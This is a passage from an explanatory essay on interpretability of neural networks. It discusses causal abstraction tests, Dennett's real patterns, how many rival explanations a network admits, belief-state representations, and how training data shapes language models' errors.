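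The graphs leave out a great deal, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from them for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The transcoder replaces the hidden layers but not attention, so a graph doesn't explain why the model draws on some earlier words and not others. The features also reproduce the hidden layers imperfectly, and the graphs include the remaining error without explaining it. The work on parameter decomposition also showed that a transcoder can produce nearly the right output by steps the original model doesn't take. Swapping Texas for California partly guards against this, because the researchers made the change in the original model.

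More recently, researchers have studied whether two models share an explanation, even if nobody can state it. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) make copies of each model and change parts that don't matter for the task. If two models work the same way, one model's internal states should be about as similar to the other's as to those of its own altered copies. A score near 1 means that the internal states don't distinguish the two models.

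The researchers first tried this on 600 small networks that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They had built six known methods into the networks, four based on sorting and two on counting. Pairs of networks that used the same method scored high. Pairs that used different sorting methods scored 0.43 on average, and pairs of a sorting network and a counting network scored only 0.01.

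Sun and Toneva then tested language models on completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Comparisons within a family averaged 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.92 for Pythia, while comparisons between the two families averaged 0.13. This agrees with earlier studies, which found that the two families solve the task differently. The Pythia models ranged from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, so an explanation of the smallest may also hold for one about 17 times its size. But to use the method, researchers must know in advance which parts don't matter, and for many tasks they don't know this.

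Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) object in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* that features, circuits and graphs are simplified stand-ins for a model. The concepts in them may come from the person doing the explaining, who then mistakes them for the model's own. "Texas", for example, is a researcher's label for a long list of numbers. The objection is a good reason to distrust labels based only on reading the texts that activate a feature. It is weaker when someone uses the label to predict what an untested change will do, as with Sacramento, because the prediction could have failed.

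### How much of the system does safety require?

Kästner and Crook think explaining one output at a time will never be enough to make AI systems safe. Nobody can test a system on every possible input, so its developers also need to know how its parts work together. They imagine an airport scanner that, like CLIP, can be misled by written labels. They argue that to rule out such failures, researchers should study networks as biologists study organisms, by identifying working parts, finding out what each does, and fitting the results into an account of the whole.

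Their examples support part of this, since knowing about CLIP's units does let people predict failures on pictures nobody has tried. But the researchers who explained the mistake had found only one kind of unit, and the curve detector is only a small part of InceptionV1. The examples show that knowledge of the parts can make a system safer, though ruling out every surprise would require a complete account, which researchers do not yet have. That account may be unattainable for a large language model if Lillicrap and Kording are right that most of what such a network has learned has no compact description.

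Duede sees no good general reason to think that the units or layers between a trained network's inputs and outputs stand for particular aspects of the world. He accepts that the network as a whole represents something in the world, since its inputs and outputs stand for things such as a person's height and weight. He compares networks to highly idealised scientific models, such as the grid model of fluids that Batterman and Rice discussed, which represents how a fluid flows on a large scale but not what the fluid is made of.

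Duede gives two arguments against reading more into the layers. The first, against accounts like Buckner's, is that each layer is a mathematical function of the one before, but combining functions is different from combining concepts. A photograph of a painting of an orchard represents the painting, but showing that it also represents the trees takes a further argument. The second concerns a network that predicts the energy needed to form a chemical compound. Its developers saw that an early layer grouped elements much as the periodic table does, and concluded that the network had learned chemistry. Duede thinks they assumed what they needed to prove.

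He also argues that a network may spread everything it represents over all its units. Changing one weight would then slightly alter how the network handles every input, and no unit would have a stable meaning of its own.

The adding networks show that this is not true of every network. Most of their hidden units follow a single frequency, and removing a frequency damages the results in a way that the mathematics explains. A combination of units can also have a meaning even if no single unit does, as with sparse features. Duede could accept both points, because he claims only that we have no *general* reason to expect meaningful parts. He also allows that researchers can study a network's activations to learn how it reaches its outputs, but he rejects treating those activations as a detailed picture of chemistry or any other subject.

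His argument therefore does little to weaken the explanation of why Claude answered "Austin", which needs only the functional kind of representation. It is a stronger objection to the assumption that a network must contain such intermediate steps because it performs well. A bank's loan system might sort applicants into categories like "foolhardy", as Zednik imagined, or it might predict defaults just as accurately without any state that a developer could identify and name.

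## How can one tell whether a proposed pattern is the system's own?

Suppose a developer claims that a loan system contains a category like "foolhardy". A sceptic might answer that anyone who searches millions of activations with that word in mind will find something that fits it, much as people find faces in clouds. The developer needs a way to show that the pattern belongs to the system and not to the person studying it.

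Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, proposed that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every element, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

### Five black bars

His example is a printed frame of 900 dots, in ten rows of 90. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so the frame shows five black bars. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

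Suppose nine of the 900 dots have the wrong colour. Ten bits are enough to pick out any dot, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so a list of the errors takes 90 bits. The list and the short rule for the bars together take far fewer than 900 bits. If the dots are random, a description almost never saves much. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames but fewer than 2⁸⁹⁰ descriptions shorter than 890 bits, so fewer than one frame in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits.

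One of Dennett's frames has errors in 25% of its dots. Listing 225 errors at ten bits each would take 2,250 bits, more than listing every dot would take. But a code that uses the fact that three in four dots are right needs only about 730 bits. The bars are still real by his test, though someone who tried only the first code would have missed them.

Dennett argues that a frame's name has to belong to a system that covers every possible frame. A typical name in a system of 2⁹⁰⁰ names needs 900 bits, so we can't shorten the description by naming the frame "F" and sending one letter. In the same way, the word "foolhardy" shortens the description of a network only if it is still shorter after we count the instructions for finding foolhardiness in the activations.

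Dennett accepts that two people can find different real patterns in the same data. In his example, Jones and Brown both bet on the colour of the next dot. Jones uses the rule for the bars and allows for some errors. Brown has noticed a regularity in the errors and uses a much more complicated rule that is wrong less often. Both make money, and Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them is right, even when their predictions differ.

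*Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that data science practice undermines Dennett's view that simple high-level models are compressed versions of a system's detailed behaviour. One difficulty is that "the chess computer wants to win" is very short, but nobody could reconstruct the computer's states from it. Dennett allows inexact copies that keep only the pattern someone cares about, but then that person's interests help decide what counts as a pattern.

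Dennett's test also reveals little about how a pattern came about. He made similar bars in two ways. One program printed perfect bars and then added errors. Another scattered dots more densely around five positions, then repeatedly recoloured small groups of dots by majority vote until fairly sharp edges appeared. The bars are real in both frames, but only the first program contained a rule for drawing them. To find out whether a system uses a pattern, someone has to examine the process and change it.

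### Testing an algorithm on the lamp network

Researchers do this with *causal abstraction*, a mapping from a detailed system to a simpler algorithm under which interventions on both have matching effects. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, give a formal definition based on work by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern. In outline, let τ translate each state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and let ω translate interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm abstracts the network if, for every input x and every permitted intervention i,

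τ(network run on x with i) = algorithm run on x with ω(i).

Every state of the algorithm must also correspond to at least one state of the network.

The usual test is an *interchange intervention*. Researchers run the network on one input, replace some of its activations with the values from a second input, and check whether the output changes as the proposed algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

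The lamp network computes h1 = max(0, x1 + x2), h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) and y = h1 − 2·h2. One candidate algorithm is "light the lamp if at least one switch is up, unless both are". We can translate h1 > 0 as "at least one is up", h2 > 0 as "both are up", and y > 0.5 as "lit".

For the input (1, 1), h1 is 2, h2 is 1 and the lamp is off. If we replace h2 with its value for (0, 1), which is 0, the output becomes 2 and the lamp is lit. The algorithm predicts this, because we have changed "both are up" from true to false and left "at least one is up" true.

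| Input | Replacement | h1 | h2 | y | Lamp in the network | Lamp in the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | h2 from (0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | lit | lit |
| (0, 1) | h2 from (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | −1 | off | off |
| (0, 0) | h1 from (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | lit | lit |
| (1, 1) | h1 from (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | −2 | off | off |

The other replacements agree too, so the accuracy is 100%.

An algorithm can also fail this test. Suppose someone proposes that the hidden layer stores the position of the first switch, and that the network then compares it with the second. If we run the network on (0, 1) but take the first switch's position from (1, 0), the algorithm predicts that the lamp is off, because both switches are now up. But the hidden activations are the same for both inputs, so replacing any of them changes nothing, and the lamp stays lit. No translation could fix this, because the hidden layer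 does not record which switch is up.

However, "count the switches that are up, and subtract two if both are" also scores 100%. To choose between the two algorithms, we have to look at the output more closely. The second row of the table gives −1, which only the counting algorithm can predict exactly. So which algorithms pass depends partly on how finely we read the output.

### Any algorithm in almost any network

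In the lamp network, each variable of the algorithm corresponded to one unit. Larger networks often spread information over many units, so researchers train a translation to find it. Most researchers allow only linear translations, which rotate the space of activations and then read off some of the new coordinates.

Sutter and colleagues proved that the test is uninformative without such a limit, because under fairly weak conditions *every* algorithm for a task passes it perfectly on *every* network that performs the task. The main conditions are that each layer gives different activations for different inputs and that suitable activations in each layer can produce any of the possible outputs. The network also needs enough units, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.

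The result depends on every input producing distinct activations, so that the activations identify the input. A sufficiently complicated translation can then recognise the inputs, compute for itself what the algorithm would do after the replacement, and pick activations that make the network give that answer. This doesn't work for the lamp network because (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same activations, but Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely keep all inputs distinct, if we ignore rounding.

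They also tested this on a small network they trained to determine whether two comparisons, x1 = x2 and x3 = x4, have the same result. With linear translations, the accuracy for an algorithm that makes both comparisons dropped substantially in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stops representing the two results separately. With non-linear translations, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so there was no longer any sign of where this happens. The most complicated translation reached more than 80% accuracy even for a network with random weights.

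The results for language models were more extreme. The models had to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the proposed algorithm was to check the order of the names and pick the person who isn't giving. Non-linear translations matched this algorithm perfectly to models with random weights, which cannot do the task. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps of training, yet the most complicated translation matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly from the start.

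The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that it will work on inputs that weren't used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues tested translations on sentences with new names, accuracy was low. So new names can expose a translation that has only memorised answers, even when new sentences with familiar names do not.

### Forty-five thousand accounts of exclusive-or

Many explanations can pass even when the translation is simple. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks to compute exclusive-or, keeping them small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units each.

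They searched this network in two ways. First, they looked for parts of the network that could compute exclusive-or with everything else removed. They found 85, and could interpret each in about 536 ways on average as a series of logic gates, such as AND and OR, for a total of 45,543 explanations. Second, they started from only two algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them. They found 159 matches with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

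Larger networks made the problem worse. When each hidden layer grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 parts of its last few layers, each of which could do the work of those layers by itself.

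These counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. Each of 85 parts may be able to compute exclusive-or by itself, and the claims conflict only if each part is supposed to be the one the network actually relies on. A part can also pass because it would work as a backup, like Suzy's stone, which would have broken the bottle if Billy's had not. The removal test in VPD is stricter because it requires that the parts left out make no difference in any combination. Exclusive-or also has only four input combinations, so a unit's activations provide little evidence about which gate it represents.

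Méloux and colleagues ask whether explanations need to be unique. Classical mechanics has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. If two explanations of a network also predict the same result for every intervention, a developer can use either. But many of those 45,543 explanations place the same gate in different units, so where a developer made a repair would depend on which explanation they used.

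### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, describe an unusually clear case of a pattern that appears in a network's output but not inside the network. They studied networks that each draw one picture. Each network receives a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input. Plotting a hidden unit's activation at each position produces a picture of that unit too.

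One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing favourites from a set of 15. Over many generations they arrived at a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted this network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then took a second network with the same layers but random starting weights, and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two networks' pictures look identical.

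The skull is nearly symmetrical, and in the bred network the symmetry appears in early layers and persists. That network uses the same units for the left and right sides, and different units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units show an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appears only in the final output.

Kumar and colleagues also varied single weights. In the bred network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture. (The bred network is therefore an exception to Zednik's point that developers seldom gain much from single parameters.)

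By Dennett's test, the symmetry is equally real in both pictures, because a description of one half also describes most of the other half. But the symmetry explains the drawing process of only one network. The trained network does not draw half a skull and reflect it, though its picture might suggest that it does.

One objection is that the trained network's symmetry might be spread over combinations of units, so that single units look disorderly. Kumar and colleagues tested this by plotting the main combinations of activations and by changing many weights together in random directions. The trained network still looked disorganised, and the bred one still changed in meaningful ways. These results weaken the objection, though the researchers could not check every combination.

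The comparison is weaker evidence about large models. It involved only a few pictures, and Picbreeder's users may have favoured networks whose small changes led to interesting new pictures, which would have selected for orderly internal structure. Kumar and colleagues suggest that language models may share the problem. They report that GPT-3, a model from 2020, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, though they asked each question only three times.

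### Limiting the translation

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear translations. In Sutter and colleagues' language model, the accuracy of linear translations rose during training roughly as the model's own accuracy did, which is what we'd expect if the translations were detecting something the model had learned. But this remedy assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some concepts are not stored that way. They also admit that they cannot formally justify trusting the linear results more. Some linear translations even scored higher than the model itself, so these translations may have partly learned the task too.

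*Really Real Patterns* (2022) suggests a more flexible limit, developed for physical systems in general, by which a system properly instantiates a pattern if a short computer program can carry out the interpretation. This limit would allow simple non-linear translations, such as "h1 > 0", and count against the large networks that Sutter and colleagues trained to find algorithms in random weights. It assumes a fair way to measure a program's length, which depends on the programming language. The choice of language matters little when programs differ greatly in length, but it could decide a close case.

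### Counting the whole description

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, apply the idea of short descriptions to the explanation as a whole. They divide the total length in two:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections needed to recover what the model does.

This is the same calculation as for the bars, where the rule was the explanation and the list of errors was the correction. Suppose Jones's rule takes 40 bits and gets 45 dots wrong, and Brown's takes 200 bits and gets 9 wrong. At 10 bits per error, the totals are 490 bits for Jones and 290 for Brown, so Brown has the better explanation.

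Gauderis and colleagues, however, look for the simplest explanation that is faithful to within a tolerance the user sets, rather than simply minimising the total. A user who can accept errors in 5% of the dots would prefer Jones's rule, because it is shorter and its 45 errors are exactly 5%. So the method gives a definite answer, but that answer depends on the user's purpose.

They also require an explanation to describe each part of the model well enough for someone to reconstruct what that part does. This rules out "it reflects half a skull" as an account of the trained network, because none of its parts reflects anything. It also partly answers Sutter and colleagues. Researchers divide the network into simpler parts and see which algorithm they make up, instead of choosing an algorithm and searching for a translation that fits.

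A short description may still be hard to understand. Gauderis and colleagues therefore add a cost for relating the parts to human concepts, and accept a new division of the network only if it shortens the description by at least as much as it adds to this cost. Because nobody can measure the cost directly, they suggest using a code that gives short descriptions to structures people tend to find understandable, such as those in which few parts are active at once.

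This works best if people can understand most of what makes an intelligent system succeed, a conjecture that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory optimism. Gauderis and colleagues give proofs that do not depend on this conjecture, and they say that if it is false for some network, researchers will find no shorter division of that network. But failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists, as researchers learned when they looked for the wrong waves in networks that perform multiplication.

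### Are two explanations the same?

Some rival explanations may differ only in wording. Sun and Toneva treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They use this principle to test whether two models share an explanation that nobody has stated.

They also used the test to compare tasks. Predicting the next word is too complicated to write down as an algorithm, so they asked when GPT-2 does it in a way that resembles identifying parts of speech. The score was 0.48 for words and punctuation in general. It was about the same for articles and prepositions, but significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend on grammar.

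The test requires researchers to know which parts of a model don't matter. It also compares activations by how well a linear transformation turns one set into the other, so it could miss a nonlinear similarity. A high score shows that two models share an explanation, but not what that explanation is. If researchers have misdescribed the smaller model, the test will lead them to misdescribe the larger one in the same way.

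### What a finite experiment can certify

The last remedy is to make more modest claims and test them properly. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, work out which claims about a network's insides a limited number of experiments can establish. The answer depends on how easily an experiment can distinguish the real network from the most similar one for which the claim would be false. They call this the information distance, D. If D is zero, no number of experiments will help. Otherwise, establishing the claim with a chance of error α takes on average at least

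ln(1/α) / D

experiments.

Suppose someone claims that a pair of attention heads in a transformer carries the answer in more than 90% of prompts. Researchers test this by replacing those heads' outputs with their values from another prompt and checking whether the model's answer changes to that prompt's answer. The number of tests needed depends on D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true rate and 90%. If the true rate is 95%, D is about 0.0167, and keeping the chance of error to 5% requires at least 180 tests. If the true rate is 91%, D is about 0.00057, and the minimum is about 5,200.

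He and colleagues built two small systems, one with feedback loops and one without, that relate inputs to outputs identically at a chosen delay. D is zero if only those inputs and outputs are observed. Recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right system after about 17 trials.

They then tested seven language models with between 0.4 and 7.6 billion parameters. Before starting, they wrote down 223 claims of the form "at most this many attention heads are enough" and predicted a range for the number of tests each would need. They established 220 of the claims, using between 32 and 45,000 tests each, and the number was within the predicted range for 89% of these. The more common method of testing a batch of prompts and reading off the result is riskier. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, using this method with 100 prompts led to accepting it 38% of the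 time.

Some of the results are more encouraging than those of Méloux and colleagues. In five models built like GPT-2 and trained from different random seeds, exactly one pair of heads out of 10,296 passed the 90% threshold. But three models from one family, which all recalled countries' capitals at least 99.9% of the time, again differed internally. The smallest sufficient set was two heads in one model and three in the other two.

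These certificates assume that the test prompts resemble those people care about, and that researchers have chosen a sensible threshold and sensible parts to count. They establish where the answer is, but not how the heads compute it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a part's causal relevance from its causal role. For example, suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain stops the bird from singing, but a bird with permanent damage there recovers its song. The sudden silencing also disturbed other regions, so it did not reveal what the silenced region does.

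Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a part is supposed to perform, then predicting which later activations should change and which should not. In the lamp network, this would distinguish between the two successful algorithms. Both imply that h2 matters, but only "subtract two if both are up" predicts how much the output falls.

### Does having the parameters settle it?

Having the parameters removes one kind of ambiguity. Someone who sees only inputs and outputs could never tell the two skull networks apart, while someone with the parameters can run any experiment on the networks and see that only one reuses its units for both sides. He and colleagues add that having the parameters makes experiments easier to run, but that experiments are still necessary because a language model has too many possible prompts to try them all.

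One cannot use the parameters to choose between explanations that are all consistent with them. Méloux and colleagues knew every weight of their small network and still had 45,543 explanations. The weights determine what would happen after any change, so a researcher can use them to show that removing a certain unit makes no difference. The researcher must decide on other grounds how many errors an explanation may make, how long its translation may be, and whether to describe h2 as "both are up" or as a number to subtract.

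The developer who claims to have found "foolhardy" can still answer much of the sceptic's doubt by fixing a simple translation in advance, testing it on new applicants of a different kind, and predicting how particular scores will change when she alters the activations. If the predictions are right, she did not imagine the pattern. But someone else might divide up the same activations differently and predict the scores just as well. Dennett would say that both patterns are real, and examining the weights would not prove him wrong.

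## When does the environment explain what the system does?

In 1969, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon described an ant crossing a beach. Its winding path would be hard to describe, but the ant is only heading home and walking around obstacles. The path's complexity comes mostly from the beach. Simon suspected that people's behaviour also looks complicated mainly because their surroundings are.

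This may also be true of neural networks. A developer and a sceptic could disagree about whether a loan system's activations contain a "foolhardy" category but still agree that people who had fallen for Ponzi schemes missed more payments in the old records. Zednik would cite that regularity to anyone who asks a why-question. A stronger claim is that the environment provides the best explanation no matter who is asking.

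But the beach alone can't explain the ant's path, since a crab could step over ripples that an ant has to walk around. The psychologist John Anderson's *rational analysis*, from 1990, therefore starts from a system's goal, its environment and the limits on its computing power. He and Lael Schooler applied this to memory and found that the longer ago a word had last appeared in New York Times headlines, the less likely it was to appear the next day, and that the chance fell along much the same curve as human memory. So people may forget things at about the rate at which they stop needing them.

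### Fitting the world without finding its rules

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein argue in *Direct-fit to nature* (2020) that brains and artificial networks learn by *direct fit*. In direct fit, a system with a huge number of adjustable parameters fits a huge number of varied examples, then handles new cases by interpolating between similar old ones, without finding the rule that produced the examples.

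Hasson and colleagues trained a network with about 180,600 weights on 10,000 points from a sine wave, with x between −5 and 5. It predicted new points within that range about as well as the sine formula, but failed outside it. They then replaced the wave outside the range with an arbitrary wiggly line and trained the same network on 30,000 points between −15 and 15. This time it predicted well throughout, whereas the sine formula would have failed outside the original range. They think real life is more like the second case, with plenty of examples and seldom a simple formula.

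Their best evidence for the importance of the environment is an experiment with photographs. A network trained on shuffled labels learned them almost perfectly but could not label new photographs. When trained on the correct labels, the same network could also label new ones. The photographs, network design and training procedure were identical, so only the relation between photographs and labels can explain the difference.

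This works because everything else stayed the same. In the first sine experiment, the training points came from a perfect sine wave, so the formula and the network fit the data equally well. Yet they disagree at x = 10, and only a difference between the models can explain that. Hasson and colleagues list five conditions for success, and only two of them concern the world and how densely the examples cover it. The other three are a network with enough capacity, a suitable goal, and some way to limit overfitting.

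Networks do sometimes find a rule. The networks that learned to add whole numbers from 30% of the possible pairs did so using trigonometry. Hasson and colleagues could reply that such a rule appears only because the researchers put it into the data. That seems right about addition, but the data did not determine which five frequencies the network would use.

### What a good predictor has to keep track of

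Sometimes it is possible to work out from the environment alone what a network must represent. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and keeps tossing it. Coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 20%. After two heads in a row, the chance that it is coin A is

0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.64 / 0.68 = 16/17,

and the best forecast for another head is

(16/17)·0.8 + (1/17)·0.2 = 13/17, or about 76%.

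| Tosses so far | Chance of coin A | Forecast for heads |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 50% |
| H | 4/5 | 68% |
| HH | 16/17 | 76% |
| HHT | 4/5 | 68% |
| HHTT | 1/2 | 50% |

The middle column is the *belief state*, the probability of each hidden state given everything observed so far. H and HHT lead to the same belief state and therefore the same forecasts for all later tosses, so a perfect predictor doesn't need to distinguish between them, though it does need to distinguish H from HH.

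The same method works when the hidden state changes over time. After each symbol, an observer multiplies the probability of each hidden state by the chance that that state would produce the symbol and move to each possible next state. The observer then adds up the results for each next state and rescales the totals to sum to 1.

In the coin example, a network that stored only its forecast for the next toss would look the same as one that stored the belief, because either number determines the other. In other processes, different beliefs can lead to the same forecast for the next step. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) describe a process that repeats 0, 1 and a random digit. Someone who starts at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the next digit is random and the one after it is 0. Someone who sees "10" should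 also give 0 and 1 equal chances for the next digit, but only a one in four chance that the digit after that is 0.

The researchers trained small transformers on processes like this and looked for the beliefs in the activations. One process had three hidden states, so each belief is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that can arise form a fractal. They found nearly the same fractal in two dimensions of the network's 64-dimensional activations. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the fractal disappeared.

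Another process repeatedly produced two random bits followed by their exclusive-or. Distances between the network's states matched distances between beliefs well (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but matched distances between next-bit forecasts poorly (0.31). Training rewarded the network only for predicting the next bit, yet its activations contained information about later bits. Shai and colleagues had to combine the activations of all the layers to find this information.

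### From toy processes to language

In those experiments, a simple process supplied all the training data. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead prompted six language models that were already trained. The prompts were sequences of 20,000 letters, such as "F Q V F Q", from 40 hidden processes, 30 of which were new. For every model and process, the researchers could read the beliefs from the best layer's activations, with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99.

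They also replaced the belief at the last ten positions with a different one. The models' forecasts then moved towards those the new belief implied, but did not when the researchers inserted a random belief. This is evidence that the models use the information. However, a belief includes the forecast for the next letter, and the researchers could not rule out that this forecast alone changed the output. The model they studied most closely typically predicted only as well as someone who remembers the last three to five letters. They had also selected processes that the models could predict well.

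In this case the relevant environment was the prompt, because the parameters did not change and the training text probably contained nothing from most of these processes. At most, the training text explains why the models can adapt to a new process. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the theory to agents that exchange information and shows that each agent's belief state is a component of the belief state of the whole.

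*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) put a hidden process into text closer to ordinary language. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight unrelated directions. The direction changed about every 20 tokens, always to a neighbour on an imaginary ring. Jerpelea then trained a new model on the text. A linear readout of the new model's activations identified the current direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew the whole set-up.

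The new model had also placed the eight directions on a ring. Jerpelea averaged its activations for each direction, using only the text before the first switch so that traces of a previous direction could not create the pattern. Of the 2,520 ways to order eight points on a ring, the true order fitted these averages best. In a control where the direction changed just as often but could switch to any of the other seven, the true order did not fit unusually well. Only the pattern of switches differed between the two cases, so that pattern is the best explanation of the ring. The ring accounted for 38% of the variation among the averages, so much of their arrangement came from something else.

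Natural language contains similar patterns. Language models tend to place the months on a circle, and Dhruva Karkada and colleagues (2026) derived this from how often words occur together. Suppose that how often two months appear near each other depends only on how far apart they are in the year, so that December and January are like June and July. A table of these frequencies then has a special form. Whatever the exact numbers, its main directions of variation are waves around the year. If the slowest waves dominate, a model that summarises the table puts month number j at

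(cos(2πj/12), sin(2πj/12)),

which is a point on a circle, with January opposite July. The proof covers simple models that represent each word by a list of numbers, but Karkada and colleagues observed the same pattern in large language models. The circle even survived when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months, probably because many other words also vary with the seasons.

### Traces of the training task

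Researchers can also predict a system's mistakes from its environment. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) applied Anderson's three factors to language models. The goal is to predict the next word, the environment is internet text, and the limits are those of a transformer. They predicted that models would do better when a task is common or the correct answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference, and then tested GPT-4.

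| Task | What differs | Accuracy in the likelier case | Accuracy in the less likely case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | How common the variant is | 42% | 23% |
| Encode a sentence in a cipher | Probability of the input | 21% | 11% |

In another test, GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. This mistake would be strange for a calculator, but it makes sense for a system that learned from text in which the first formula is common and the second is very rare.

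OpenAI later trained o1 to reason at length before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024). Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It did about equally well on common and rare versions of most tasks, but a difference reappeared when they made the tasks harder, for example by asking it to sort words that all begin with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. If the effect persists as models improve, researchers will need harder examples to detect it.

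A cipher's frequency helps predict where models will make mistakes, but it is less useful for explaining what goes wrong. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method for writing better instructions, which helped most with uncommon ciphers. One possible reason is that the instructions tell models what to do when counting past the end of the alphabet. If so, models often failed at that step, which nobody could have learned from the frequencies alone.

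Explanations of this kind can also become too flexible. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on the results of policy research and found no significant link between their accuracy and how often other researchers had cited a result. Accuracy was only 39% on a famous study of daycare centres, in which parents came late more often after the centres introduced fines for lateness. The environment could explain this too, since most text presumably implies that fines deter people. But if the models had answered correctly, we could have explained that by the environment as well, because the study is so well known. We can only explain the models' answers this way if we say in advance which regularity in the text they will follow.

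For many commercial models, we also don't know what the environment was. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tests models on obscure programming languages. Because the training data could not be inspected, the paper relies instead on counts of public code repositories, which are between 340 and more than 60,000 times smaller for these languages than for Python.

### Do good networks end up alike?

If the environment largely determines what networks learn, different networks should develop similar representations. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that these representations become more similar as networks improve. According to their *Platonic representation hypothesis*, networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text converge on a shared model of the world that produced the pictures and text.

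To test this, they compared which items each network represents as most similar. Better vision models matched one another more closely, and better language models matched vision models more closely. But the highest score for a match between language and vision models was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues translated one text model's representations into another's without knowing which representations came from the same text. This could work only if the two sets had similar shapes. But in 2026, Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that common similarity measures give larger networks higher scores even when the networks have nothing in common. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall shape disappeared, but the networks still tended to agree on which items are close neighbours.

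This supports the weaker hypothesis that networks may learn from their environments which things are most alike without arranging everything in the same way or using the same steps. For example, the GPT-2 and Pythia models that completed sentences about John and Mary had learned from similar kinds of text but did the task differently.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

A network can predict an environment accurately without learning the law behind it. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planets that obeyed Newton's law of gravitation, and it became very good at predicting their positions. They then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet, and searched for a formula that matched its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The formulas they found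 made no physical sense and differed from one sample of solar systems to the next.

This doesn't contradict the work on belief states, which concerns the information a perfect predictor must keep, such as a planet's position and velocity. That work doesn't imply that the predictor must use Newton's law. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses almost 80 years before Newton explained them with a force, and both descriptions fit the same orbits.

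The regularity a network learns can depend on its design. Ziming Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a transformer trained on planetary motion learned to fit ellipses when it had access to a long history of positions, but came to represent forces when they restricted it to the most recent ones. The planets were the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference.

### Patterns that people can't see

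An *adversarial example* is an input altered very slightly to make a network misclassify it. An altered photograph of a dog may still look like a dog to everyone, while the network confidently classifies it as a frog. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019) showed that the environment explains at least some of this behavior, which many researchers had regarded as a malfunction.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment with photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The researchers altered each picture so that a trained network would classify it as the next kind on the list, and changed the label to match. Pictures of dogs, for instance, were labeled "frog", though they still looked like dogs. The researchers then trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary ones. If it had learned from what people can see, it would have labeled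 ordinary dogs as frogs and been wrong about almost everything. But it got 44% right, compared with 10% for guessing. It must have learned from the invisible alterations, and the same faint patterns must help identify frogs in ordinary photographs.

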